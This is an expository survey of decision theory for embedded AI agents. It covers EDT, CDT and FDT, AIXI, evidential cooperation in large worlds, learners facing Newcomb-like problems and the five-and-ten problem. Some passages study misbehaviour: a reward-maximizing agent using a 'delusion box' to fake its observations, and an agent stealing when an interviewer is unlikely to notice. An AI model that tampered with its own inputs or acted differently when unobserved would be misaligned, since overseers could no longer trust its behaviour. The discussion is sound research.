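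The three approaches differ in what they hold fixed when the agent compares its options:

| | Copy's move | Forecast by a predictor that runs the agent's function | Parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| **CDT** | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| **FDT** | Varies | Varies | Fixed |

FDT therefore cooperates with the copy, takes one box and pets the kitten, the choices that Everitt and colleagues count as winning. It also refuses to pay in John's case, because no output of his decision function affects the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT's formula for expected utility looks just like CDT's. But CDT holds fixed whatever is not an effect of the physical act, while FDT holds fixed whatever does not depend on the decision function's output.

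MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that FDT combines. They add a variable to the causal graph for the agent's decision rule, alongside the one for its decision. The theories then maximize these expected utilities:

> EDT: E[U | decision, observations]
>
> CDT: E[U | do(decision), observations]
>
> FDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

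FDT's formula leaves out the observations, which makes the theory *updateless*. This matters if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time seldom fills the second box for them, so they win about $11,000 on average. An FDT agent takes only the second box even when it can see that both are full, and wins about $990,000 on average. The obvious objection is that an agent that sees $1,001,000 and takes $1,000,000 gives up $1,000 to keep to a policy whose benefit it has already received.

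The other idea is the logical notion of dependence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, intervening on the decision rule could mean changing how the code behaves in one room, or supposing that it behaves differently wherever it runs. CDT uses the first, physical reading, and FDT uses the second, logical one. MacDermott and colleagues show that an updateless version of CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but still defects against its twin. Only the logical reading makes the twin's move depend on the player's rule. EDT cooperates with or without updating, because it needs only the correlation.

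The main complaint about the logical theories is that nobody has fully defined them. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that timeless and updateless decision theory had both "eluded explicit formalization", and MacDermott and colleagues still describe updateless and functional decision theory as lacking formal definitions. An EDT agent can estimate the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents choose. A CDT agent can, in principle, assign actions to such agents at random, provided that no predictor foresees the assignment. An FDT agent has no comparable experiment, because nobody can make a given program produce a different output from the one it does produce. MacDermott and colleagues think the agent would need a formal theory of logical causality.

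The gap matters most for agents that are not exact copies. Suppose Neal's predictor forecasts people's choices from their schooling, using records of how others with the same schooling chose. It never runs the agent's decision function, so the forecast seems fixed, which seems to favour taking both boxes. But some of the people in the records may have reasoned exactly as the agent does, and FDT has no rule for how much of their behaviour to count as the output of the agent's function. Kosoy and Appel's test for whether a world runs a program is one attempt at such a rule, but the theory it belongs to also has large gaps.

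MacDermott and colleagues suggest instead using an updateless version of EDT, which conditions on the agent's decision rule and so requires only ordinary probabilities. It seems to differ from FDT only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers do not consider well defined. The agent still needs a prior that links its rule to how other things behave.

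## Correlations with things the agent never observes

In most of the examples so far, the agent eventually sees some effect of what it was uncertain about, for example by opening the box or collecting a payoff that depends on the copy's move. Now suppose the copy is so far away that no signal will ever pass between it and the agent. AIXI would ignore such a copy for two reasons, and a naturalistic model removes only one of them.

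AIXI judges each program only by the percepts it prints, but a program may compute far more than that. For example, it might simulate a vast universe and print only what one camera records. Suppose two programs print the same percepts, but the distant copy helps its neighbours in only one of them. No percept will ever change the ratio of their weights, and neither will AIXI's own choice, because AIXI never treats its choice as evidence.

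A naturalistic agent can learn about the copy by acting. In the example of the friendly and hostile universes, cooperating made the friendly one more likely before any percept arrived, and would have done so even if the agent never observed the other player's move. But the agent's hypotheses must represent that move. Meulemans and colleagues' universes cover only the agent's actions and percepts, so two worlds that differ only in some unobservable region count as the same universe. A hidden state like that of Everitt and colleagues, or a full physical description, can represent the difference.

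The other reason is that AIXI's utility is a sum of rewards, which it receives only through its percepts. If helping means giving up a reward of 1 and all the benefits occur where the agent will never see them, helping lowers the sum by 1, whatever the agent believes about its copy. The same is true of a naturalistic agent that maximizes reward. The agent has a reason to help only if it also cares about the state of the world.

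### Valuing what one cannot see

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) defined such a utility function for agents that have to learn how the world works. He wanted to stop them from deceiving themselves. Orseau and Ring had described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-maximizing agent could use it to receive the top reward of 1 at every step. If the agent would otherwise average 0.8 in a world with the box, it will prefer to use the box once it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner.

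Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, and then calculates utility from what is going on inside that program:

> u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here *z* is a possible history of the program's internal states. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can neither see nor hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. If happy dogs are worth 1 and unhappy dogs 0, and his model gives a 90 per cent chance that they are happy, his utility is 0.9. A delusion box could show him happy dogs, but it would not make the real dogs happier.

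The formula doesn't require *z* to affect a percept, so *z* could include places the agent never observes, such as a distant planet. But the agent uses only the most probable program. If that program has a small universe, the agent gives distant places no weight, even if a program with a large universe is almost as probable. An agent that cares about distant places should average over programs instead. Hibbard's model also gives the agent's own actions a probability of 1, so they are not evidence about anything. His agent can value a distant copy's welfare, but it can't learn from its own choice what the copy will do.

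The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as text or pictures of a person, to match with structures in the model. If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps looking. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later version of the proposal, utility depends on the agent's entire history because the history determines the model. New observations can therefore change what the utility function is about.

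### When the agent's physics changes

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. AIXI avoids this *ontological crisis* because its percepts stay the same whatever physics it believes in. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and reward is only a proxy for those changes.

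He proposes translating the old utility function with a map that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. A second map goes the other way. He chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible and both predict similar percepts. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, and then learns that it has five. A simple search mapped the new middle square to the two inner squares of the old model with about equal probability and matched the ends of the two corridors, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

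This agent can see when it has reached an end, which helps determine the map, but it has no such help with a place it can't observe. Suppose both models include a distant planet that is permanently either happy or miserable. A map that swaps the two conditions simulates the old model just as well and predicts the same percepts. De Blanc's criterion can't rule out this map, so an agent that valued the planet's happiness might end up valuing its misery. Requiring the map to treat distant matter the same way as nearby matter would help, but that takes models with more structure than his lists of states, and he left such models to others.

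### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that an agent can have good reason to help the values of others it will never meet. The argument, now usually called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, has four main premises:

1. The world contains a very large number of agents that cannot affect one another.
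2. Some of them reason about this kind of choice in similar ways but want different things.
3. They care about what happens in distant places, and they can help one another's values at low cost.
4. A rational agent takes account of what its choice indicates about similar agents' choices, as evidential and functional decision theory recommend.

Such an agent should therefore help the others' values, because it can then expect more of them to help its own.

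A spatially infinite universe would satisfy the first premise, and Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who describes such a universe as the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Oesterheld adds that even someone who gives a large world only a 50 per cent chance should pay more attention to it, because their choice matters more there. This argument does not work for all values, since someone who cares about average welfare may have more influence in a small world.

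The second premise is harder to make precise. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple rule for how different agents' decisions correlate, beyond what would follow from solving decision theory and Bensinger's problem of naturalized induction. So the argument relies on correlations that nobody yet knows how to calculate. Oesterheld also mentions that an AI would need to be able to infer the existence of universes it can't observe, and that some AIs will not care about them.

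Suppose our agent belongs to a group that wants less suffering, and a second group wants more art. Each group has a million members, not counting our agent, and all of these agents live out of one another's reach. Each can produce either 1 unit of what its own group wants or 4 units of what the other group wants. This might be because the first group lives where there is little suffering left to relieve but hardly any art, while the second lives where there is plenty of art but much suffering.

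Suppose also that if our agent helps the other group's values, this raises the probability that each of the other agents does the same by 1 percentage point. It should then expect 10,000 more art lovers to reduce suffering, for a gain of 40,000 units. It should also expect 10,000 more members of its own group to produce art, which loses 10,000 units, and it gives up 1 unit itself. The net gain is 29,999. Under EDT, the value of helping depends on the agent's model and on its utility function:

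| | Utility over percepts | Utility over the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Dualistic model** | −1 | −1 |
| **Naturalistic model** | −1 | +29,999 |

An agent that follows CDT gets −1 in all four cases, because its help has no effect on what the others do.

### How similar the others must be

With only one distant partner, a correlation this weak would not be enough. Oesterheld calculates that an EDT agent should help a single partner if

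> benefit > cost / [P(partner helps | I help) − P(partner helps | I don't)]

If the partner is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the agent does, the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. If helping raises the probability that the partner helps by 1 percentage point, the benefit must be more than 100 times the cost. Many partners can make up for weak correlations because the expected benefits add up while the agent's own cost stays the same.

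They can't make up for a correlation with the wrong agents. If an agent's helping raised the probability that others help by 5 percentage points in its own group and by 1 point in the other, its values would lose 50,000 units and gain only 40,000. An agent whose decisions correlate only with near-copies' decisions should not help anyone else's values, since near-copies probably share its own. Oesterheld doubts that correlations are so narrow, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. That makes a correlation between the groups plausible. In this example, though, helping is worthwhile only if that correlation is more than a quarter as strong as the one within the agent's group, and the argument gives no reason to expect any particular ratio.

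Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what our agent does, but Oesterheld thinks this is rare. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would presumably raise your estimate of how many others cooperate. When there are only two options, it is also impossible for every pair of agents to be opposed, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Among *n* such agents, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is large. This limit applies only to the average, so a particular agent could still be an exception.

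Another objection is that most agents have never thought of this argument. Oesterheld accepts that acting on a reason tells you nothing about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Our agent should therefore count only those who have considered the argument and take it seriously. With 100 such agents in each group, a correlation of 1 percentage point still gives a net gain of 2 units, but with only 10, helping loses 0.7 units. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents might not correlate with us at all, and relies on there being enough agents in the remainder. Agents who benefit without helping anyone don't increase what our agent gives up by helping.

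In Oesterheld's variation on Hofstadter's game, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is then hardly any further evidence about theirs, so EDT no longer gives a reason to cooperate. People on Earth often have this sort of information about each other, which is partly why Oesterheld thinks the argument matters little in everyday life. An agent cannot receive such information from a place that no signal reaches, so the argument for cooperating with agents there avoids this problem.

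### What distant agents want

An agent and distant strangers can't ask each other what they value. In the example with two groups, the agent gains only if the art lovers guess correctly that others want less suffering. If wrong guesses do no good, helping is worthwhile as long as the art lovers guess correctly at least slightly more than a quarter of the time. The agent can't check their guesses, but it can get some idea of how accurate they are from how hard it finds it to guess what the art lovers want.

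Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth want many different things, so nobody should assume their own values are common elsewhere. He also suggests leaving the details to successors who will know more. These are good reasons not to dismiss other values, but they don't show that anyone's guesses about them will be accurate enough.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a general condition for when cooperation pays. Each agent has a *type*, which covers its values and its situation, and beliefs about how likely other agents are to be of each type. With two types and a very large number of agents, a compromise benefits an agent if

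> P(other type) × gain from their compromising > P(own type) × loss from own type's compromising

In our example the gain is 4 and the loss is 1, so the agent must believe that more than 20 per cent of the others belong to the other group. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can include doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough.

Agents that can divide their resources have a less drastic choice. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources, and the benefit to either group's values is the square root of what the agent spends on them. The best symmetrical compromise is then:

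| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Share spent on the other type's values | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

Treutlein finds that in this kind of case the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability, because each agent gives less to the other type and also expects fewer agents of that type to give anything back. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly. So uncertainty can make the gains from cooperation very small, though it need not eliminate them.

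The agents also have to arrive at the same compromise without talking. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a *dependency equilibrium*, a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each agent does as well as it can, given what its action indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium, but so is any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium in which the agents choose independently. This leaves too many equilibria for an agent to work out what to do from the concept alone.

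Treutlein suggests that agents might independently settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains from cooperating. But some agents can occasionally do better by forming a smaller compromise among themselves. If the agents they leave out go back to pursuing only their own values, there may be no compromise that every group has reason to keep.

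## Whether experience can replace a model of oneself

An agent can observe what a nearby copy of itself does, but not what a copy beyond the reach of any signal does. If the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the nearby copy every day, it will see the copy make the same move as it does each time. A dualistic agent could perhaps learn from these observations to expect cooperation when it cooperates, without any model of itself.

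AIXI has a suitable hypothesis for this, a program in which the other player repeats the agent's move. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the simplest possible environment returns each action as the percept. Suppose a program that does this and also computes the payoffs is 20 bits long, so its starting weight is 2^-20, or about one in a million. As long as the moves keep matching, AIXI never discards this program, and the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts can't fall below that weight. Each time AIXI gives a matching move a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times.

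An agent that updates on its own actions may be a less reliable learner here. Wyeth and Hutter define *joint AIXI*, which predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of matching percepts shrinks towards zero. This happens because updating on those actions can keep shifting weight towards hypotheses that mispredict the percepts. No program can print such a sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. In deterministic environments, rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 removes the problem.

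### Playing against a copy

Agents in repeated games have an ordinary reason to cooperate, because the other player may punish a defection later. In an example from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), two Bayesian players who care about later rounds end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Meulemans and colleagues remove this reason by studying agents that care only about the current round.

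Such an agent gains 1 by cooperating if the other player repeats its move, since it gets 2 instead of 1. It loses 1 by cooperating if the other player's move is independent of its own. It should therefore cooperate once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to repeat its move.

Suppose a dualistic agent starts with a 10 per cent weight on repetition. It divides the rest between a player who always defects (4.5 per cent) and one who tosses a coin (85.5 per cent). The other player is in fact a copy with the same beliefs. The weights change like this:

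| Record so far | Repeats my move | Always defects | Tosses a coin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% | Defect |
| Three mutual defections | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | Defect |
| Four mutual defections | 50.4% | 22.7% | 26.9% | Cooperate |
| Then one mutual cooperation | 78.9% | 0% | 21.1% | Cooperate |

The copy switches to cooperation in the same round as the agent, so nothing contradicts the belief that the copy repeats the agent's move. From then on, both cooperate.

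The agent learned this only because it changed its move. Four mutual defections fit a player who always defects just as well as one who repeats the agent's moves, and the agent can tell them apart only by cooperating. If it had started with a 4 per cent weight on repetition and divided the rest in the same proportions, that weight would have risen towards 45 per cent without ever reaching half. The agent would then have defected forever and never discovered its mistake. An agent that cared about later rounds might have cooperated once as an experiment.

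Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent can follow exactly the same rule. Its universes contain either an identical copy of itself or an unrelated player, and every player in them follows a deterministic policy. Let α be the starting weight of the copy hypothesis and *m* the probability that an unrelated player would have made the moves seen so far. The embedded agent cooperates if

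> α > m / (1 + m)

and so does a dualistic agent that gives the weight α to an environment that repeats its move. After four defections in the example, *m* is about 0.109, so the threshold is 9.9 per cent, just below the agent's 10 per cent.

The two agents explain their success differently, and the dualistic agent's explanation, that its cooperation causes the other player's, is false. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a large α is also easier to justify for the embedded agent, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They consider the environment that repeats the agent's move to be ad hoc. This argument isn't decisive against AIXI, since a program that repeats a move is also very short.

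Whether a dualistic agent can learn the correlation depends on which environments its designer allows it to consider. Models of repeated games often assume that players act independently within a round, so they give the agent a separate forecast for each other player and multiply the forecasts together. Each forecast can then depend on every earlier move but not on the agent's current move. If such an agent cares only about the current round, it will defect against its copy however many times their moves have matched. Meulemans and colleagues find that, without the independence assumption, dualistic and embedded agents can settle into the same patterns of play.

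### The first game and the unfamiliar one

Before the first round there is no record, so *m* is 1 and the rule requires α to be more than one half for cooperation. An embedded agent that only suspects it is facing a copy will therefore defect too. But it can also act on evidence other than the record. If it inspects the other room and finds its own program there, in the same state and with the same inputs, α rises almost to 1 and it cooperates on the first move.

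The same inspection gives a dualistic agent no reason to think that its move controls the other room, especially if it can see that no wire connects the two. To have such a reason, it would need to have played earlier games in which it found its own program next door and the two moves then matched. Experience can teach it to expect matching moves, but only after the first few games, and a game that happens only once may matter more than any of those.

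Unfamiliar situations cause a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can use its model of itself to predict similar agents in situations new to both. Suppose that, after a thousand matching rounds, the referee shows one player a red card and the other a green one. If the player who sees red knows that the other room runs the same program, it can predict the other player's move by working out what it would do on seeing green. An agent that has only learned that the two moves match will expect another match, and it will be wrong if the program responds differently to the two colours. This second agent could also learn how the cards affect the moves, but it would need more rounds.

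How the agent varies its moves also matters. If the agent experiments by tossing a coin, its copy will toss a different coin, and about half of these moves won't match. A single mismatch rules out the hypothesis that the other player always makes the same move as the agent. The agent may then miss that their deliberate moves do match, unless it tracks random and deliberate moves separately.

### Imitating a planner that models itself

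A designer who already has an embedded planner can skip the learning by copying the planner's predictions into a single environment and making a dualistic agent certain that this environment is the true one. The two agents then make the same choices if both simply maximize expected reward.

Giving the dualistic agent only the environment part of each universe does not generally work, as the friendly and hostile universes showed. In the general form of that counterexample, which Meulemans and colleagues work out, each side makes the less usual move in its universe with probability ε instead of 10 per cent. If 0 stands for cooperating and 1 for defecting, averaging over the two universes gives

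> P(agent 0, environment 0) = ½(1 − ε)² + ½ε²
>
> P(agent 0, environment 1) = ε(1 − ε)

These add up to 1/2, the total probability that the agent produces a 0. Dividing the first by 1/2 gives the embedded agent's prediction after it has produced a 0:

> P(environment 0 | agent 0) = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

The agent that received only the environments always predicts 1/2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the embedded planner expects to gain 1 − 8ε(1 − ε) by cooperating, so it cooperates if ε is below about 14.6 per cent. The other agent expects to lose 1 by cooperating, whatever ε is, so it defects.

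A faithful imitation also has to change as the game goes on. When ε is 10 per cent, the embedded planner at first expects the other player to cooperate with probability 82 per cent if it cooperates itself and 18 per cent if it defects. After one round of mutual cooperation, it is almost sure that it is in the friendly universe, and the probabilities rise to about 90 and 82 per cent. Cooperating in the second round is then worth about 1.80 and defecting 2.64, so a planner that cares only about the current round defects. Experience has weakened the correlation because the moves are independent within each universe and the planner now nearly knows which universe it is in. In the single environment that imitates it, the other player must therefore appear to respond strongly to the agent's first move and only slightly to its second.

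The embedded planner and its imitation make the same moves, so the claim that an agent needs a naturalistic model to treat its decisions as evidence must be about where the agent's predictions come from, not which actions it can choose. The planner derives the 82 and 18 per cent from its beliefs about what kinds of players there are, whereas the imitation starts with them as basic assumptions about what its button does. If the designer decides that friendly universes are more common than hostile ones, they can correct the planner by changing one weight, but they have to give the imitation new probabilities for every history.

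### Rewarding what has worked

Many learning systems estimate how much reward follows each action and favour the action with the highest estimate, without using any hypotheses about the world. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that this procedure results in EDT, and calls this trivial to prove. The average reward that has followed an action is an estimate of the expected reward given that action, which is the quantity EDT maximizes. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is nearly always right, the average reward is higher for taking one box, so the learner favours one-boxing without needing a model of the predictor or of itself.

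*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports tests of simple learners on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a robot either makes a repair or doesn't, and on a prisoner's dilemma. In both, they learned the action with the highest expected utility.

A learner's conclusion depends on whose experience it averages. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a learner that pooled the experience of many agents would conclude, as EDT does, that it is better to leave the kitten alone. A single agent that learned only from its own experience, and had the parasite either all its life or never, would find that petting is better by 1 every time.

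*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the value of each action in environments that can respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. It proves that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, which is one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy.

Newcomb's problem shows how restrictive this is. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor reads *p* from the agent's code and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with probability *p*, using its own random numbers. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which wins $1,000. Always taking one box would win $1,000,000, but a learner that compares actions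 can't settle on that policy.

This may seem to contradict Oesterheld's result, but the two concern different averages. Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds with *p* at 90 per cent and then 100 rounds with *p* at 10 per cent. Its average winnings are:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **First 100 rounds** | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| **Last 100 rounds** | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| **All 200 rounds** | $820,000 | $181,000 |

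Taking both boxes does better within each period, but taking one box does far better overall, because the agent took one box mostly when the predictor was filling it. The overall averages favour one box only because the policy changed. If the agent then stops changing its policy, the new rounds gradually outweigh the old ones, and taking both boxes ends up with the higher average.

Two copies that learn this way face the same problem. If they experiment using the same random numbers, their moves always match, their averages approach 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and they learn to cooperate. If each uses its own random numbers, and cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds and defects in the rest, cooperating brings 1.90 on average and defecting 2.90, so the learners will drift towards defection even though they run the same program.

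Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting. But they found that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it, and so never settles on any policy.

An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies. If it tries each value of *p* for a long stretch and records its total winnings, it will find that always taking one box pays best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements a small infra-Bayesian agent for Newcomb-like problems.

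Other environments respond to what an agent would do in situations it never faces. One might reward an agent for pressing a button under a red light only if it would not have pressed it under a green one, and then never show it a green light. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that do this by simulating the agent. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring this ability with a battery of them. Trial and error might still succeed in any one of these environments, since an agent may happen to have the right policy and get rewarded for it.

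### When someone else gives the score

Developers often train a system on scores from an overseer. Oesterheld (2019) examined *approval-directed agents*, which aim to get the highest score they can. If the overseer bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action, the agent uses one decision theory to choose the action, and the overseer uses a second to calculate the score.

In Newcomb's problem, either theory can decide the outcome. Suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but never learns what is in the opaque box. An overseer who follows EDT gives a higher score for taking one box, and one who follows CDT gives a higher score for taking both. The agent can find the higher-scoring action by trial, whichever theory it follows, so it ends up doing what the overseer's theory recommends.

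If the overseer instead opens the box and gives one point for each dollar the agent has won, the agent faces Newcomb's problem again, with points in place of money. The agent's own way of choosing then determines what it does. To predict how such a system will treat its copies, an engineer therefore needs to know what the overseer can see as well as how the system learns.

### Language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. When it plays a game in text, one network predicts both its own moves and the reports of what happened. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to their embedded agents, whose universes also generate actions and percepts together. Once the model's move, "cooperate", is in the text, it can affect the model's prediction of the other player's move like any other word. Whether it does so correctly depends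 on what the model has learned about how the two moves are correlated.

The comparison between embedded Bayesian agents and language models has limits. An embedded Bayesian agent updates its beliefs exactly, on one unbroken history. Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights on batches of separate episodes, and the model then adapts to its current context. Making this process reliably approximate Bayesian prediction is an open problem. Developers also often train the predictive network further by rewarding behavior that has worked, which can teach it habits of cooperation or defection that don't come from predicting the other player. The proofs of Meulemans and colleagues apply to agents that plan in specified ways and do not extend to a model that reasons in words before it acts.

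Two runs of the same model can behave differently, since developers usually have it pick each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Suppose a model knows that it cooperates half the time in some game, and the two runs use separate random numbers. Then its own move is no evidence about the other run's move. If it instead thinks it equally likely that it cooperates 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, it is in the same position as the agent with friendly and hostile universes, and its own cooperation is evidence that the other run will cooperate too. If the randomness is switched off and the inputs are identical, the two runs should match.

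A model's writing about Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of how it would act when facing such a problem. Philosophers have published arguments for both choices, and a model that has learned from their writing can explain either argument without acting on it in a game. In a game, a model trained to be agreeable may cooperate with everyone, so cooperating with a copy shows sensitivity to similarity only if the model cooperates less with an unrelated player for the same payoffs. Over many rounds with feedback, a model could also learn by trial that the other player's moves match its own, as the dualistic agent did in its fifth round. A single game with no feedback rules out that explanation, unless training already included many games of the same kind.

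## Considering actions one may be certain not to take

An agent that models itself may become certain what it will do before it has finished deciding. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own program and inputs can't avoid this. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and the output of a known program on known inputs is a logical truth. The agent then has no way to calculate what its other options would lead to. The probability of an outcome *e* given an action *a* is

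> P(e | a) = P(e and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take *a*, the denominator is 0. The numerator is also 0, because *e* and *a* together cannot be more probable than *a* alone, so the fraction is undefined. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player that is certain both rooms will defect can calculate that defecting brings 1. The formula gives no value for cooperating, so the player can't tell whether defecting is a mistake.

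A dualistic agent doesn't have this problem, because its actions are inputs and have no probabilities. CDT also avoids it if the causal model already specifies what each action would bring about in each hidden state. EDT and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do have the problem, because they divide by the action's probability, which can be zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might try to do without probabilities and prove what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent and its universe are two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

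The universe returns 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

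The explanation depends on two facts about logic. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that if the agent outputs 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe returns 0.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it, and outputs 5 because 5 is greater than 0.
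2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true. The agent does not output 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Because it does not take the ten, any statement of the form "if it takes the ten, then..." is true in the logician's sense, whether the statement ends with the agent getting nothing or getting a million dollars. The agent's mistake is to compare options using this kind of "if". Further thought does not correct the mistake, because the agent's choice makes the statement it relied on true.

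Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making 10 the default. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the two bills will take the ten, because the correct proof is very short. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the universe is harder to predict. Replacing the universe with a more complicated program that has the same outputs makes the shortest proof a misleading one again.

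People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who is asked what would happen if they took the five might give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because the five is the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can yet describe exactly what people do right, not to predict that intelligent machines will get stuck like this.

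The answer looks easy to an outside observer, who can imagine a different program in the agent's place. Imagining this already assumes the dualistic model, which divides the world into an agent and a function of what the agent does, and the agent inside the problem has no such function.

### Keeping every action possible

If no action has probability zero, the ratio is always defined. Everitt and colleagues require this of their models, and Meulemans and colleagues call it the *grain of uncertainty*. A designer can meet this condition by adding a single hypothesis, a universe in which all actions and percepts are random.

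The ratio may still be a poor guide. Suppose a player gives 99 per cent of its weight to a universe in which it and its copy both defect, and 1 per cent to the random universe. If it cooperates, it must be in the random universe, where the copy is as likely to defect as to cooperate, so cooperating is worth 1. Defecting is worth about 1.005, so the player defects. The random universe determines the player's move, even though the designer added it only to avoid dividing by zero and it contains no information about how copies behave.

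Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case in which an agent almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and such damage would have many other bad effects. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent, however good the right path is. They also point out that a proof can still mislead an agent that has some uncertainty. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem may make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case in which it does.

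A designer could instead make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. One way is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it might treat its experiments as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

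This has the obvious drawback that the agent sometimes takes the five. It can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because doing something unpredictably may have different results from doing it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that the agent commits only as a rare random experiment, so the agent's experience suggests that stealing is profitable. But if the agent starts to steal routinely, the interviewer will see this in the code and hire someone else.

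### Filling the gap with a limit

Meulemans and colleagues have another method for an agent that really is certain of its action. They take a sequence of beliefs that approach the agent's own, each of which gives every action a positive probability. The missing conditional probability is the limit of the conditional probabilities in the sequence. They call the result a *conditional completion*.

Suppose a player is certain that it and its twin will both cooperate. In Meulemans and colleagues' example, the nearby beliefs assign probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, a player that defects should be certain that its twin defects too. In the limit as ε goes to 0, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so the player has good reason to cooperate, as it was certain it would.

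Now suppose that, in the nearby beliefs, each player defects with probability ε independently of the other. These beliefs also approach certainty that both will cooperate. But if the player defects, the probability that its twin cooperates is 1 − ε, which approaches 1, so defecting is worth 3. The same choice of limits is available to a player that is certain both will defect:

| The player is certain that | In the nearby beliefs, moves are | Cooperating | Defecting |
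|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Always the same | 2 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | Independent | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | Always the same | 2 | 1 |
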